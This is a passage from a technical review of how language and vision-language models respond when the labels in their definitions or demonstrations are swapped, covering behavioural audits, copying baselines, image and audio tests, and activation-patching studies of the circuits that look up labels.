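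Comparing "reassigned demos" with "demo conflict" shows how much the original codebook adds when the demonstrations contradict it, which is 0.048 for Mistral. Like the switch rates, this figure measures the effect of a whole codebook prompt, not just the definitions.

A model can score in the middle of the range while ignoring the reassigned definitions. Assassinations and terrorism make up about 51% of the BFRS development texts, and the other 49% have the same correct label under both mappings, so such a model would still score roughly 0.49 × 0.774 = 0.38. Mistral's 0.370 under "definition conflict" suggests that it hardly followed the new definitions. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a different label, Mistral's score in this condition fell to 0.025, and aligning the demonstrations raised it to 0.704.

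Mistral's score rose from 0.245 to 0.370 when the researchers added demonstrations that contradicted the reassigned definitions. Part of this gain probably came from the demonstrations helping with the ten categories that kept their labels.

Llama's score moved the other way. It scored 0.562 with reassigned definitions and no demonstrations, compared with 0.704 with the original codebook alone, so it seems to have followed the reassignment fairly often. Adding contradictory demonstrations lowered its score to 0.392, so the demonstrations evidently outweighed the new definitions.

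The category names themselves influenced the results. Replacing them with neutral identifiers under "definition conflict" raised Mistral's score from 0.221 to 0.480 on CCC, but only from 0.370 to 0.400 on BFRS.

With access to probabilities, an experimenter could measure all three influences directly. This extension of the earlier split into *R* and *P* is not in the paper. Let *m* be the margin of a query's original label over the label that replaces it. Let *d* be +1 with original definitions and −1 with reassigned ones, and let *z* do the same for the demonstration labels. Then

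*m* = *P* + *Dd* + *Rz*,

where *D* is the contribution of the definitions. Writing *m*₊₋ for the margin with original definitions and reassigned demonstrations, and so on,

*D* = (*m*₊₊ + *m*₊₋ − *m*₋₊ − *m*₋₋) / 4

*R* = (*m*₊₊ − *m*₊₋ + *m*₋₊ − *m*₋₋) / 4.

If *P* is 1.0, *D* is 0.4 and *R* is 0.8, the margin is 2.2 with nothing reassigned, 1.4 after reassigning only the definitions, 0.6 after reassigning only the demonstrations, and −0.2 after reassigning both. The answer changes only when both are reassigned. Half the queries should come from each category so that label bias cancels out. If the definitions and demonstrations strengthen each other, their effects won't simply add, and (*m*₊₊ − *m*₊₋ − *m*₋₊ + *m*₋₋) / 4 will differ from zero.

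### How much comes from copying nearby labels

Retrieved demonstrations can improve accuracy even if the model does little more than copy their labels. To estimate how much copying alone could help, Mishra and colleagues gave the same retrieved examples to their nearest-neighbour classifier, which outputs the most common label among them and breaks ties by similarity.

On the BFRS development set, Mistral scored 0.545 with the codebook alone and 0.794 with the codebook and demonstrations. The nearest-neighbour vote scored 0.765. It therefore recovered

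(0.765 − 0.545) / (0.794 − 0.545) = 88%

of the gain from retrieval. Across the development and test sets of BFRS and Manifesto, the figure ranged from 74% to 93%. The researchers left CCC out because its gain was too small for a stable ratio.

The vote does well because one label usually dominates the demonstrations. On average, the most common label accounted for 76% of the demonstrations in a BFRS prompt, 70% in CCC and 53% in Manifesto. Liu's experiments with a single shared label show how strongly such a majority can influence a model's answer. In one Manifesto prompt, the query was a statement that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. Human coders labelled it "market regulation", but Mistral answered "economic growth", the label on the most similar example.

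A model that copies labels from the examples in its prompt will also change its predictions when those labels are swapped, so a high switch rate is weak evidence that the model has learned from its prompt how assassinations differ from terrorism. But similar scores for the vote and the models don't prove that the models copied. When the two leading labels had almost equal support on BFRS, the vote was right 49% of the time, Mistral 58% and Llama 63%. When the retrieved labels were unanimous, the vote was slightly more accurate than either model.

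The researchers also retrieved two examples from each category, which leaves no majority label to copy. Mistral's test score on BFRS was 0.719 with these balanced prompts, compared with 0.782 with the same number of nearest examples chosen regardless of category. The reported label swaps all used the nearest examples, so running them on the balanced prompts would be a useful next step.

### What fine-tuning strengthens

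A separate audit gave the models definitions but no demonstrations. The researchers reassigned every definition in ten different ways and recorded which mapping Mistral's answers matched:

| Dataset | Reassigned definition | Original label | Another valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| BFRS | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Manifesto | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |

Choosing labels at random would match the reassigned definition about 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, so Mistral was close to chance by this measure. Llama-3.3-70B followed the reassigned definition more often on smaller samples of CCC and BFRS, at 24.5% on both, but never on Manifesto.

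On BFRS and Manifesto, most of Mistral's answers matched neither the original nor the swapped labels, which suggests confusion as well as reliance on the original labels. The wording of the entries may have contributed, since Halterman and Keith's BFRS entry for RIOT begins by stating what "a riot" is. Mishra and colleagues changed only the label attached to each entry, so the reassigned entry would still define a riot, but under another name.

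The researchers next fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human-labelled texts from each dataset, making six versions, and repeated the audit. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the reassigned definitions fell by 3 to 4 points for both models on CCC. It rose reliably only for Llama on Manifesto, by 2 points. The intervals for these changes came from paired resampling of both the reassignments and the documents.

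Every label in the training data followed the original mapping, so nothing in training required the models to check the definitions. Gains in ordinary accuracy therefore may not show that a model is following them. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82 in Halterman and Keith's experiments, but a model could achieve much of that gain by learning which labels the human coders had used for similar texts.

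Mishra and colleagues caution that a model's agreement with a mapping does not show what inside the model caused the agreement. In the "aligned" condition, an answer that matches the reassigned mapping could come from the definitions, the demonstrations or both. The audit also changes only the names of the categories, so it doesn't test whether a model can apply a new boundary between them.

### Other tests of definitions

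Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested changed category boundaries by giving nine models definitions of toxic language borrowed from other datasets. A narrow definition of hate speech made the models underuse the positive label by about 12 percentage points, and a broad definition of toxicity in gaming made them overuse it by 13. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it is little help in detecting a wrong definition. Definitions can therefore change which cases a model puts under a label, even if models rarely accept a reassigned label name.

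Results on reassigned labels are harder to interpret when the old names remain in the prompt. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) reassigned the names of 15 kinds of political event. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged a weighted F1 of 0.064 to 0.191 against the new mapping, depending on the kind of prompt. But the instructions, the output examples and some definitions still used the original names, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of the names' familiar meanings from the effect of this conflicting guidance. A prompt with short definitions scored 0.566 with neutral names such as LABEL_1 and 0.105 with reassigned names.

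They also found that reversing the order of the entries in their fullest codebook changed 21% of predictions but barely affected accuracy. A test that reassigns definitions therefore also needs a comparison in which only the order of the entries changes.

As in a label swap, interpreting the score depends on which answers count as correct. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested every rearrangement of three definitions of how one sentence relates to another, and measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with correct definitions and averaged 0.74 with rearranged ones, and the paper concludes that models rely heavily on definitions. If the original labels counted as correct throughout, as the paper's description of the score implies, a model that perfectly followed the rearranged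 definitions would have averaged about −0.2, assuming the labels were equally common. GPT-4's small drop would then mean that it mostly kept the original meanings.

Ordinary accuracy can hide that a model isn't using its definitions. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) studied small models built to choose among options that each have a name and a definition. Deleting every definition left one model's accuracy almost unchanged (0.856 against 0.849), although it scored 0.797 when the options kept their definitions but had only letters for names. On a set of support tickets where only the definition stated the rule, Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, scored 0.789 when the options were named "escalate" and "hold" and 0.909 when they were named A and B.

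The researchers' first version of the ticket test had a flaw that is easy to repeat. It gave one option a specific rule and the other only "none of the above applies", and the models favoured whichever option had the more specific text. This looked like a preference for one of the letters until they wrote similarly detailed definitions for both options.

A model may also fail to apply a definition because the definition is unclear. Tai and Li, who also worked on the main study, describe a codebook for statements by European leaders. The original, trained coders reached an agreement score of 0.78, while independent coders working from the published text reached about 0.43. Giving people the same reassigned codebooks as the models would help show how many of the errors come from the wording.

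Even a perfect learner would not always follow a definition. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) worked this out for a task of predicting a number from five others. They measured a description's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would improve predictions by the same amount. A very precise description is worth about 106 demonstrations if it is certain to concern the right task, but only 4.7 if there is a 10% chance that it doesn't. After 100 demonstrations, the less reliable description is worth 83.5 further demonstrations, because the learner can by then tell from the examples whether it applies. A model can therefore reasonably give less weight to a definition that its demonstrations contradict.

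The language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested relied too little on precise descriptions when they answered immediately, but most came close to the ideal when they could reason first. Mishra and colleagues limited answers to 30 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning, so their results may understate how well a reasoning model would follow reassigned definitions. In He and colleagues' experiment, asking small models to reason step by step raised the score on reassigned labels only from 0.081 to 0.152, though the leftover original names may have kept the score low.

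## Label tests on images and audio

When demonstrations pair labels with photographs or recordings, a model can read the labels without using what they describe. Labels such as "cat" and "dog" still show which answers are possible and what format they take. A test therefore has to check whether the model uses the images or sounds, as well as whether it follows the labels.

### Checking that the images matter

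A vision-language model is a language model with an added component that converts images into a form the model can process alongside text. Early studies disagreed about whether such models use the images in their demonstrations. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023), removing or replacing these images hardly changed the results, while replacing the labels with random words reduced scores to nearly zero. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) found that random or missing images clearly hurt classification and captioning. In *From Introspection to Best Practices* (2024), the effect depended on the task.

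One likely reason for the disagreement is that models can do many tasks without the demonstration images. For example, a model can caption a new photograph by looking at it and imitating the style of the earlier captions. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces tasks that a model can't solve without the demonstration images. In one, each image shows a clock and the answer is the product of the two numbers its hands point to. The paper also includes a baseline that keeps the text of the demonstrations but removes their images.

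The same baseline is useful in a label swap. Without images, the demonstrations should contain no mapping from inputs to labels, so *R*, the part of the margin that comes from following the demonstrations, should be close to zero. If it isn't, the text probably reveals the mapping, for example through a question that names the object in the picture.

Running the same task in text is also useful, because a model that fails to learn a rule from labelled images may still learn it from text. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, asked models to find the odd one out among several objects, with demonstrations showing whether colour or shape mattered. With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.4% when the objects were described in text and 63.6% when it was given pictures of them. Without demonstrations, it did slightly better with pictures. The gap with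 four demonstrations was much smaller for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 80.5% with text and 76.1% with pictures.

### Three label conditions and a copy rate

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) compared three kinds of labels in tasks that involved classifying photographs, items of clothing and computer-drawn shapes. Each task had four equally common classes. The labels were the true class names, the same names shuffled among the demonstrations, and arbitrary words that each replaced one class name throughout the prompt.

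Rostami also recorded the copy rate, the share of answers that match the last demonstration's label. A copy rate of 25% does not indicate copying here, because that label is correct for about a quarter of the queries.

Suppose a model can name 90% of the images correctly without demonstrations. Three simple ways of answering would give these results:

| Behaviour | True labels | Shuffled labels | Arbitrary labels | Copy rate with true labels |
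|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the demonstrations | 90% | 90% | 25% or less | About 25% |
| Copies the last label | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Learns only from the pairing | 90% | About 25% | 90% | About 25% |

Similar scores with true and shuffled labels suggest that a model isn't using the pairing of inputs and labels, but they don't show what it does instead. If both scores are high, it is probably relying on what it learned in training. If both are low and the copy rate is high, it is probably copying from the prompt. With only one demonstration, shuffling within the prompt changes nothing, so equal scores are uninformative.

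None of the three conditions is a full label swap, so none tests whether a model would label cats "dog" if the demonstrations consistently did so. Rotating the class names would test this.

### When correct demonstrations lower accuracy

Rostami tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters. This table gives their accuracy on the photographs without demonstrations and with the largest number in the main comparison, which ranged from 4 to 16 depending on the model:

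| Model | True labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92% → 64% | 28% → 32% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 84% → 25% | 16% → 16% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 84% → 24% | 28% → 16% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72% → 4% | 32% → 16% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92% → 57% | 32% → 21% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 60% → 40% | 28% → 24% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 100% → 71% | 40% → 21% |
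| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |

Only the last two models clearly learned the arbitrary labels. SmolVLM-2B kept most of its accuracy with true labels but learned almost nothing from arbitrary ones, so stable accuracy doesn't prove that a model is using its demonstrations.

Rostami sorts the models into those that "collapse" and those that resist it, but the boundary is unclear. LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 29 points on the photographs and counts as resistant, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 28 and counts as prone to collapse. Each run used only 25 queries per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

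Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 94% with no demonstrations to 43% with one correctly labelled demonstration. It rose to 61% with two, then settled in the low 40s before reaching 38% with 64. All the model's answers were still valid labels, so invalid output can't explain the fall.

Copying explains the first drop well. With one demonstration, 83% of Qwen2-VL-2B's answers repeated the demonstration's label. That label was correct for about a quarter of the queries, so a model that copied this often could score at most about 25% + 17% = 42%. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 43%, which means nearly all its wrong answers repeated the demonstration's label.

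With more demonstrations, the copy rate fell to 35–42%. Accuracy was 44–61%, so the model answered 39–56% of queries wrongly. If it was right whenever the last label happened to be correct, it copied a wrong label on only 10–17% of queries. Rostami's statement that copying accounts for almost all the lost accuracy therefore holds for one demonstration but not for longer prompts.

Rostami also suggests that these models fall back on what they learned in training. That can't explain why Qwen2-VL-2B did worse with true labels, since it named 94% of the photographs correctly from its training alone.

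Some of the lowest scores are far below chance mainly because the model stopped giving valid labels. For LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M, the share of answers that were not valid labels rose to 90–98% as accuracy collapsed.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Rostami also tested four commercial models. On the photographs, Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 kept their accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% without demonstrations to 12% with four, then partly recovered with eight. Sonnet made no errors on the drawn shapes. With arbitrary labels, all four models improved, reaching 50–89% with eight demonstrations, so Sonnet could learn a new assignment of labels from images even though demonstrations with true labels had lowered its accuracy.

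The fall is too large to be sampling noise, but it is hard to explain. The test with true labels used 24 to 40 queries and one random seed, so 12% is about three to five correct answers. A model that copied the last label would score around 25%, and one that ignored the demonstrations would stay near 88%. Invalid answers could lower the score to 12%, but Rostami's comparison of invalid answers covers only three open models.

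Rostami also used a stricter prompt with the arbitrary labels than with the true ones. It asked for a single word, because the commercial models tended to give long answers. Part of Sonnet's better performance with the arbitrary labels could therefore come from the prompt. Repeating the true-label test with the stricter prompt would show how much.

### Shuffled labels on recordings

In the audio version of this test, a demonstration pairs a recording with a transcript or a label. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied six audio-language models and shuffled the labels for two of them, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. They removed all written instructions from these prompts, so the models had to infer the task and the answer format (such as all capitals) from one to eight demonstrations.

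When each recording in the demonstrations was paired with its correct label, Qwen2.5-Omni used the required format in 88.6% of answers and Phi-4-Multimodal in 96.6%, averaged over the different numbers of demonstrations. Shuffling the labels did not change how often the models used the format. This makes sense because an answer in capitals shows the format whichever recording it is paired with.

The effect on the tasks themselves varied:

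| Task | Possible answers | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotion | 4 | Accuracy stayed similar for both models |
| Recognising the speaker's gender | 2 | Accuracy fell only for Qwen2.5-Omni, with larger numbers of demonstrations |
| Transcribing speech | Open-ended | Errors clearly increased |

Piao and colleagues conclude that the models use demonstrations mostly to learn the possible answers and the format. The results for emotion support this, but the comparison with transcription is less fair than it looks because, as in the text experiments, shuffling leaves far more pairs correct when there are only a few possible answers. Consistently swapping the gender labels would better test whether the models can learn from how inputs and labels are paired.

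A second test blocked the models' access to either the recordings or the labels in the demonstrations. Without the labels, accuracy on emotion and gender fell almost to zero, since the prompts had no instructions and the models had little else to indicate what kind of answer to give. Without the recordings, accuracy usually fell less. The exception was again Qwen2.5-Omni on gender, where accuracy fell sharply. Both tests therefore suggest that this model did use the recordings for that task.

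### When demonstrations help models trust the image

Demonstrations can also bring large benefits. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited images so that the correct answer conflicted with what a model would predict from its training. For example, models often answer "two" when asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has. Other images showed animals in the wrong colour, traffic signs in the wrong shape, and objects in unusual positions.

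With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on these edited images rose by 27.2 percentage points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 for the 32-billion-parameter version. On images that matched expectations, accuracy rose by only 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 for the smaller one. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image.

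Controls with the 32-billion-parameter model show that the demonstration images mattered:

| Task | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 16 with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 32.1% | 54.4% | 28.4% |
| Naming colours | 80.3% | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| Naming shapes | 86.4% | 94.5% | 81.5% |

Blank images may mislead the model, though, because a blank square labelled "3" suggests that the answer has nothing to do with the image. Leaving the images out would better measure what they contribute.

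The researchers also shuffled the labels in a test with simple drawings. The largest model's score fell from 81.1% without demonstrations to 57.5% with 32 shuffled ones. The 2-billion-parameter model's score hardly changed, going from 63.7% to 63.4%. The largest model was evidently sensitive to which label was paired with which drawing, while the smaller one seems to have ignored the pairing.

Some of the improvement on edited images could come from a change in label bias. The demonstrations included each possible answer about equally often, which may have made a model more willing to give unusual answers. In the direction task, objects face up or down in all of the edited images and none of the ordinary ones, so a shift towards answering "up" and "down" would look like better vision. The colour task is better evidence of improved vision because both kinds of image use the same six colours.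 On that task, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 70.0% to 96.7% on edited images and fell only from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones.

### Why the studies reached different results

The studies tested different abilities. Wang and colleagues used correct labels with their ordinary meanings, so the models had to look at the picture rather than rely on what they expected of peacocks. Swapped labels would require the models to see the picture correctly and then give a different word for it. Success on Wang and colleagues' test is only weak evidence that a model can do that.

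The choice of queries also matters. Wang and colleagues' largest gains came on images that models often got wrong without demonstrations. Rostami's photographs were easy for most models, so demonstrations could raise accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot. The instructions also differed. The audio study removed them, whereas Wang and colleagues included the question with every demonstration, which made the task clear from the start.

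These differences don't explain why correct examples caused such large losses in some models. Model size partly explains them, but Llama-3.2-11B lost far more accuracy than SmolVLM-2B. Some small models in Wang and colleagues' study also did much worse with demonstrations. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy at counting circles in simple drawings fell from 95.0% to 23.3% with 16 demonstrations.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the only model in both image studies, lost accuracy in both. In Wang and colleagues' tests with realistic images, its score fell on all five tasks, by 1.0 to 21.7 points. This suggests that the choice of model explains more of the disagreement than the choice of images. Running Rostami's three label conditions on the larger Qwen3-VL models would test this directly.

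## What a swap changes inside a model

A behavioural swap measures how far the demonstrations move the answer, but different computations could move it by the same amount. A model might recognise the query as a complaint and look up the label that goes with complaints, or it might copy the label of whichever demonstration shares the most words with the query. Measurements inside the model can help distinguish these computations and show whether the influence of the demonstrations (*R*) and that of word meaning (*P*) come from different parts of the model.

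In the most detailed study of this kind, Gao and Gao traced the computation mainly in Qwen3-4B and repeated many of the tests in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and each layer adds its output to the list, so the residual stream is always the sum of that first representation and the layer outputs so far.

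Most layers have two parts. Attention heads move information from one token's residual stream to another's, and a component called an MLP then processes each token separately. One token can therefore affect another only through attention.

To decide what to move, a head computes a search vector for the receiving token, and a key and a value for each token up to that point. It compares the search vector with every key, turns the match scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. If only two tokens are available and their scores are 2 and 0, the first gets a weight of e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 and the second gets 0.12. The key thus determines how much a token contributes, and the value determines what it contributes. (The usual name for the search vector is "query", but it has nothing to do with the query that the model must classify.)

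### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the basic procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect.
2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its internal values.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite some of its values with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the first prompt.

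Suppose the margin for "positive" is 3 nats with natural labels and −3 with swapped ones. If copying one head's output from the swapped run into the natural run lowers the margin from 3 to 1.5, that output accounts for 1.5 nats, or 25%, of the 6-nat change caused by the swap.

Patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both film prompts contain reviews, so a patch between them would not reveal the parts that detect that a text is a review.

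Patching values from the swapped run into the natural run tests whether the natural values are necessary for the answer, while patching in the other direction tests whether they are enough to restore it. If either of two heads can do the same job, replacing one head's values may not change the answer even though both heads contribute.

### How the model answers a foo/bar prompt

Here is a prompt of the kind that Gao and Gao used, shortened to four demonstrations:

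```
The train was late and the seats were dirty -> bar
A lovely walk along the river -> foo
The hotel lost our booking twice -> bar
Dinner with my sister was a delight -> foo
Nobody replied to my complaint ->
```

The demonstrations support "bar". According to Gao and Gao, the model gets there as follows:

1. The residual stream at each label token stores the label's identity, such as "bar".
2. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers add the class of the preceding text. The first "bar" now also carries the information that it followed something unpleasant.
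3. At the final arrow, the model works out the class of the query. In Qwen3-4B, two heads in layers 22 and 23 account for about 40% of the effect of changing that class.
4. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, match the query's class against the stored classes and copy the labels that fit. In this prompt they copy "bar" from the first and third demonstrations.
5. Later heads and MLPs turn what the readers copied into a higher probability for "bar", though part of the readers' output affects the probabilities directly.
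6. About two dozen other heads lower the probability of the most recent label, which is "foo" here.

Interpretability researchers call a set of components that work together like this a circuit. The model can look up a reversed label because the class stored in step 2 describes the text, not the label. In support of this step, *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a simple classifier could read the class of a text from the label token after it, whether the label was correct or wrong.

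Gao and Gao tested the last steps by replacing each head's output with its average. Doing this to 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while doing it to 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Doing it to 24 of the heads that suppress recent labels raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, and made the model favour whichever label came last. The readers are biased towards recent labels, so a small order effect in a model's answers may be the net result of two larger, opposing effects.

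The lookup also depends on repetition. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. Gao and Gao traced part of this to a signal at the final arrow that shows whether any label has appeared twice. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy little from the labels. A swap test with one demonstration per class could therefore fail because the lookup never starts, even if the model has no strong prior preference.

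### Separating the label from the class

If a label token stores both a label and a class, it should be possible to change one without the other. Gao and Gao did this by exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which changes only the labels, and separately by replacing one demonstration's text with a text of the other class, which changes only a stored class. They then patched the keys or the values at the label tokens for the eight readers with the sharpest attention:

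| Change to the prompt | Full effect on the margin | Effect through the eight readers' keys | Effect through their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one text with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The exchange acts through the values, and the change of class acts through the keys. We would expect this if the readers use the stored class to choose a label token and then copy the label's identity from that token. The two full effects come from different sets of prompts, so we can't directly compare their sizes.

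The attention values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 of Qwen3-4B accounted for 86% of the full effect of the label exchange. Three of the 72 groups of attention heads that share keys and values in those layers accounted for about half of the effect.

The control for the second experiment was a same-class replacement of equal length, which moved the margin by only 0.08 nats (interval −0.07 to 0.23). The particular wording therefore had little effect on average, so copying by surface resemblance is an unlikely explanation on these prompts.

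*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows what can go wrong without a control patch. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying attention heads' outputs from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats. A control patch from a prompt that also required subtraction raised it by 1.34 nats. The first patch had therefore moved the general context of the prompt instead of a specific operation, even though the heads were necessary for the task and a classifier could read task information from them.

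The evidence for separate keys and values is strongest in Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao report that the separation holds in the other two models, but most of the figures they list for those models come from patching keys and values together. Changing one text also had much smaller effects in those models (0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama). Even for Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao attribute 2.35 of the 2.87 nats to the keys in layers 21–29 in their text, but their list of effects gives 2.35 for keys and values combined. The separate results for the eight readers are safer to rely on.

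### Why patching every layer proves nothing

Gao and Gao also got the largest number in the table, −7.18 nats, when they patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer. This patch would reproduce the swap in any transformer, so the result doesn't prove that the label tokens carry the whole swap.

The two prompts differ only at the label tokens. Every other token enters the first layer with the same representation in both runs, so the exchange can affect it only through the label tokens' keys and values. If we overwrite those with the ones from the exchanged prompt, every other token leaves the first layer exactly as it would in the exchanged prompt. The same argument applies to every later layer. The final arrow is one of these tokens, so the model predicts the same probabilities after it as it would for the exchanged prompt.

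This argument would hold even for a network with random weights, so a perfect result shows only that the patching code works. An informative patch has to leave some routes unpatched, for example by changing only the values or only some layers. In SmolLM3, patching the keys and values at the label tokens in only layers 21–29 accounted for 2.94 of the 5.55 nats.

### Why the shares may not add up

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effect of replacing one part of a model can depend on what the other parts are doing. So even for a restricted patch, 86% does not mean that the rest of the model contributes 14%.

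Return to the example with margins of 3 and −3. Suppose that replacing a head's output in the natural run lowers the margin from 3 to 1, while restoring the natural output in the swapped run raises it only from −3 to −2.5. The head's effect is 2 nats by the first measure and 0.5 by the second. The difference of 1.5 nats is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

interaction = 3 − 1 − (−2.5) + (−3) = 1.5.

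The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar internal values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measures. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and 0.919 when two names changed places. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A label swap leaves most of the prompt unchanged, so the interaction is probably small, but changing every label at once could make it larger.

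Gao and Gao's results include a clear interaction between attention heads. In layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B, removing the heads outside the original circuit one at a time produced effects that added up to a loss of 0.01 nats on one set of prompts. Removing them all together produced a loss of 0.36 nats.

### Where word meaning enters

When the labels are real words, Gao and Gao conclude that the contribution of their meaning, *P*, lies outside the circuit.

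One result offered as evidence that the MLPs supply word meaning is that removing those outside a few late layers reduced the margin by 3.8 nats when the labels were natural words and by only 1.1 when they were arbitrary symbols. However, if these figures are for Qwen3-4B, whose full margins were 5.40 nats with natural words and 1.62 with symbols, the removal reduced the margin by about 70% in both cases. That suggests the MLPs matter for the task in general, and is weak evidence that they supply word meaning in particular.

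Removing the late attention heads outside the circuit raised *P* by about 2 nats in all three models, so on balance these heads reduce the influence of word meaning. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers also kept only the circuit's heads at the final arrow and replaced the outputs of all the others with their averages. *P* rose by 2.8 nats, more than doubling. Word meaning can therefore influence the answer without the other heads at that position, and the MLPs are a likely source of this influence. But the circuit's own heads were still active and could have contributed to it. A more direct test would be to remove them too and check whether *P* persists.

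When the labels were real words, the circuit that the researchers had found with arbitrary labels preserved only about a quarter of *R* in Qwen3-4B and a little under half in the other two models. They had to add 110 heads to the Qwen circuit, bringing it to 189 out of 1,152, before it preserved nearly all of *R*. More heads seem able to copy a word such as "animal" than an arbitrary token, so a study of a model's internals during a full swap should use the real label words from the start.

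### Label words as anchors

Before this circuit was described, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar idea in *Label Words are Anchors*. They suggested that in early layers, the label words in the demonstrations gather information from the text before them, and that later layers use this information to produce the answer. They tested this mainly in GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

One experiment blocked label tokens from attending to any earlier text. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the models' predictions a great deal, while blocking it in the last five layers, or for random non-label tokens, had little effect. In the same study, the label tokens that received the most attention from the end of the prompt in later layers tended to match the model's answer.

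Another experiment shows more directly that the internal states at label tokens hold more information than the label word itself. The researchers discarded the demonstrations and kept only the internal states at the label words and at formatting such as "Review:". GPT-J's average accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.6%. When they kept the label words and formatting only as plain text, it fell to 40.8%.

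Unlike the later key and value patches, the anchor experiments don't separate the label's identity from the class of the text. The studies also seem to disagree about which layers matter most. Wang and colleagues found the largest effect in the first five of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, while Gao and Gao found that the class arrives in the middle layers. One explanation is that the early block damages more than the class. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model's five most probable next words included "World", "Technology" and "Politics" before the block, and a line break, "The" and "A" after it. The model still ranked the correct label above the other labels, so the block had mainly removed information about what kind of answer to give.

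In some models, demonstrations influence one another more than either account implies. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that in Gemma-2 2B, collecting information from separate demonstrations explained only part of the model's performance. The representations of later demonstrations also contained information from earlier ones, especially the one just before. Changing one label could therefore alter how the model represents the next demonstration.

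### Late layers that copy misleading labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied consistently reassigned labels on 14 datasets. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to the residual stream at intermediate layers, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

Up to a certain layer, accuracy was similar with correct and reassigned labels. After it, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with reassigned ones. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Removing parts of the model after layer 16 gave these average accuracies, with the original labels counted as correct:

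| Part of GPT-J removed | Reassigned labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Late layers entirely | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Late attention heads account for nearly all of the recovery. The effect was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, where removing the late layers raised accuracy with reassigned labels by less than one point.

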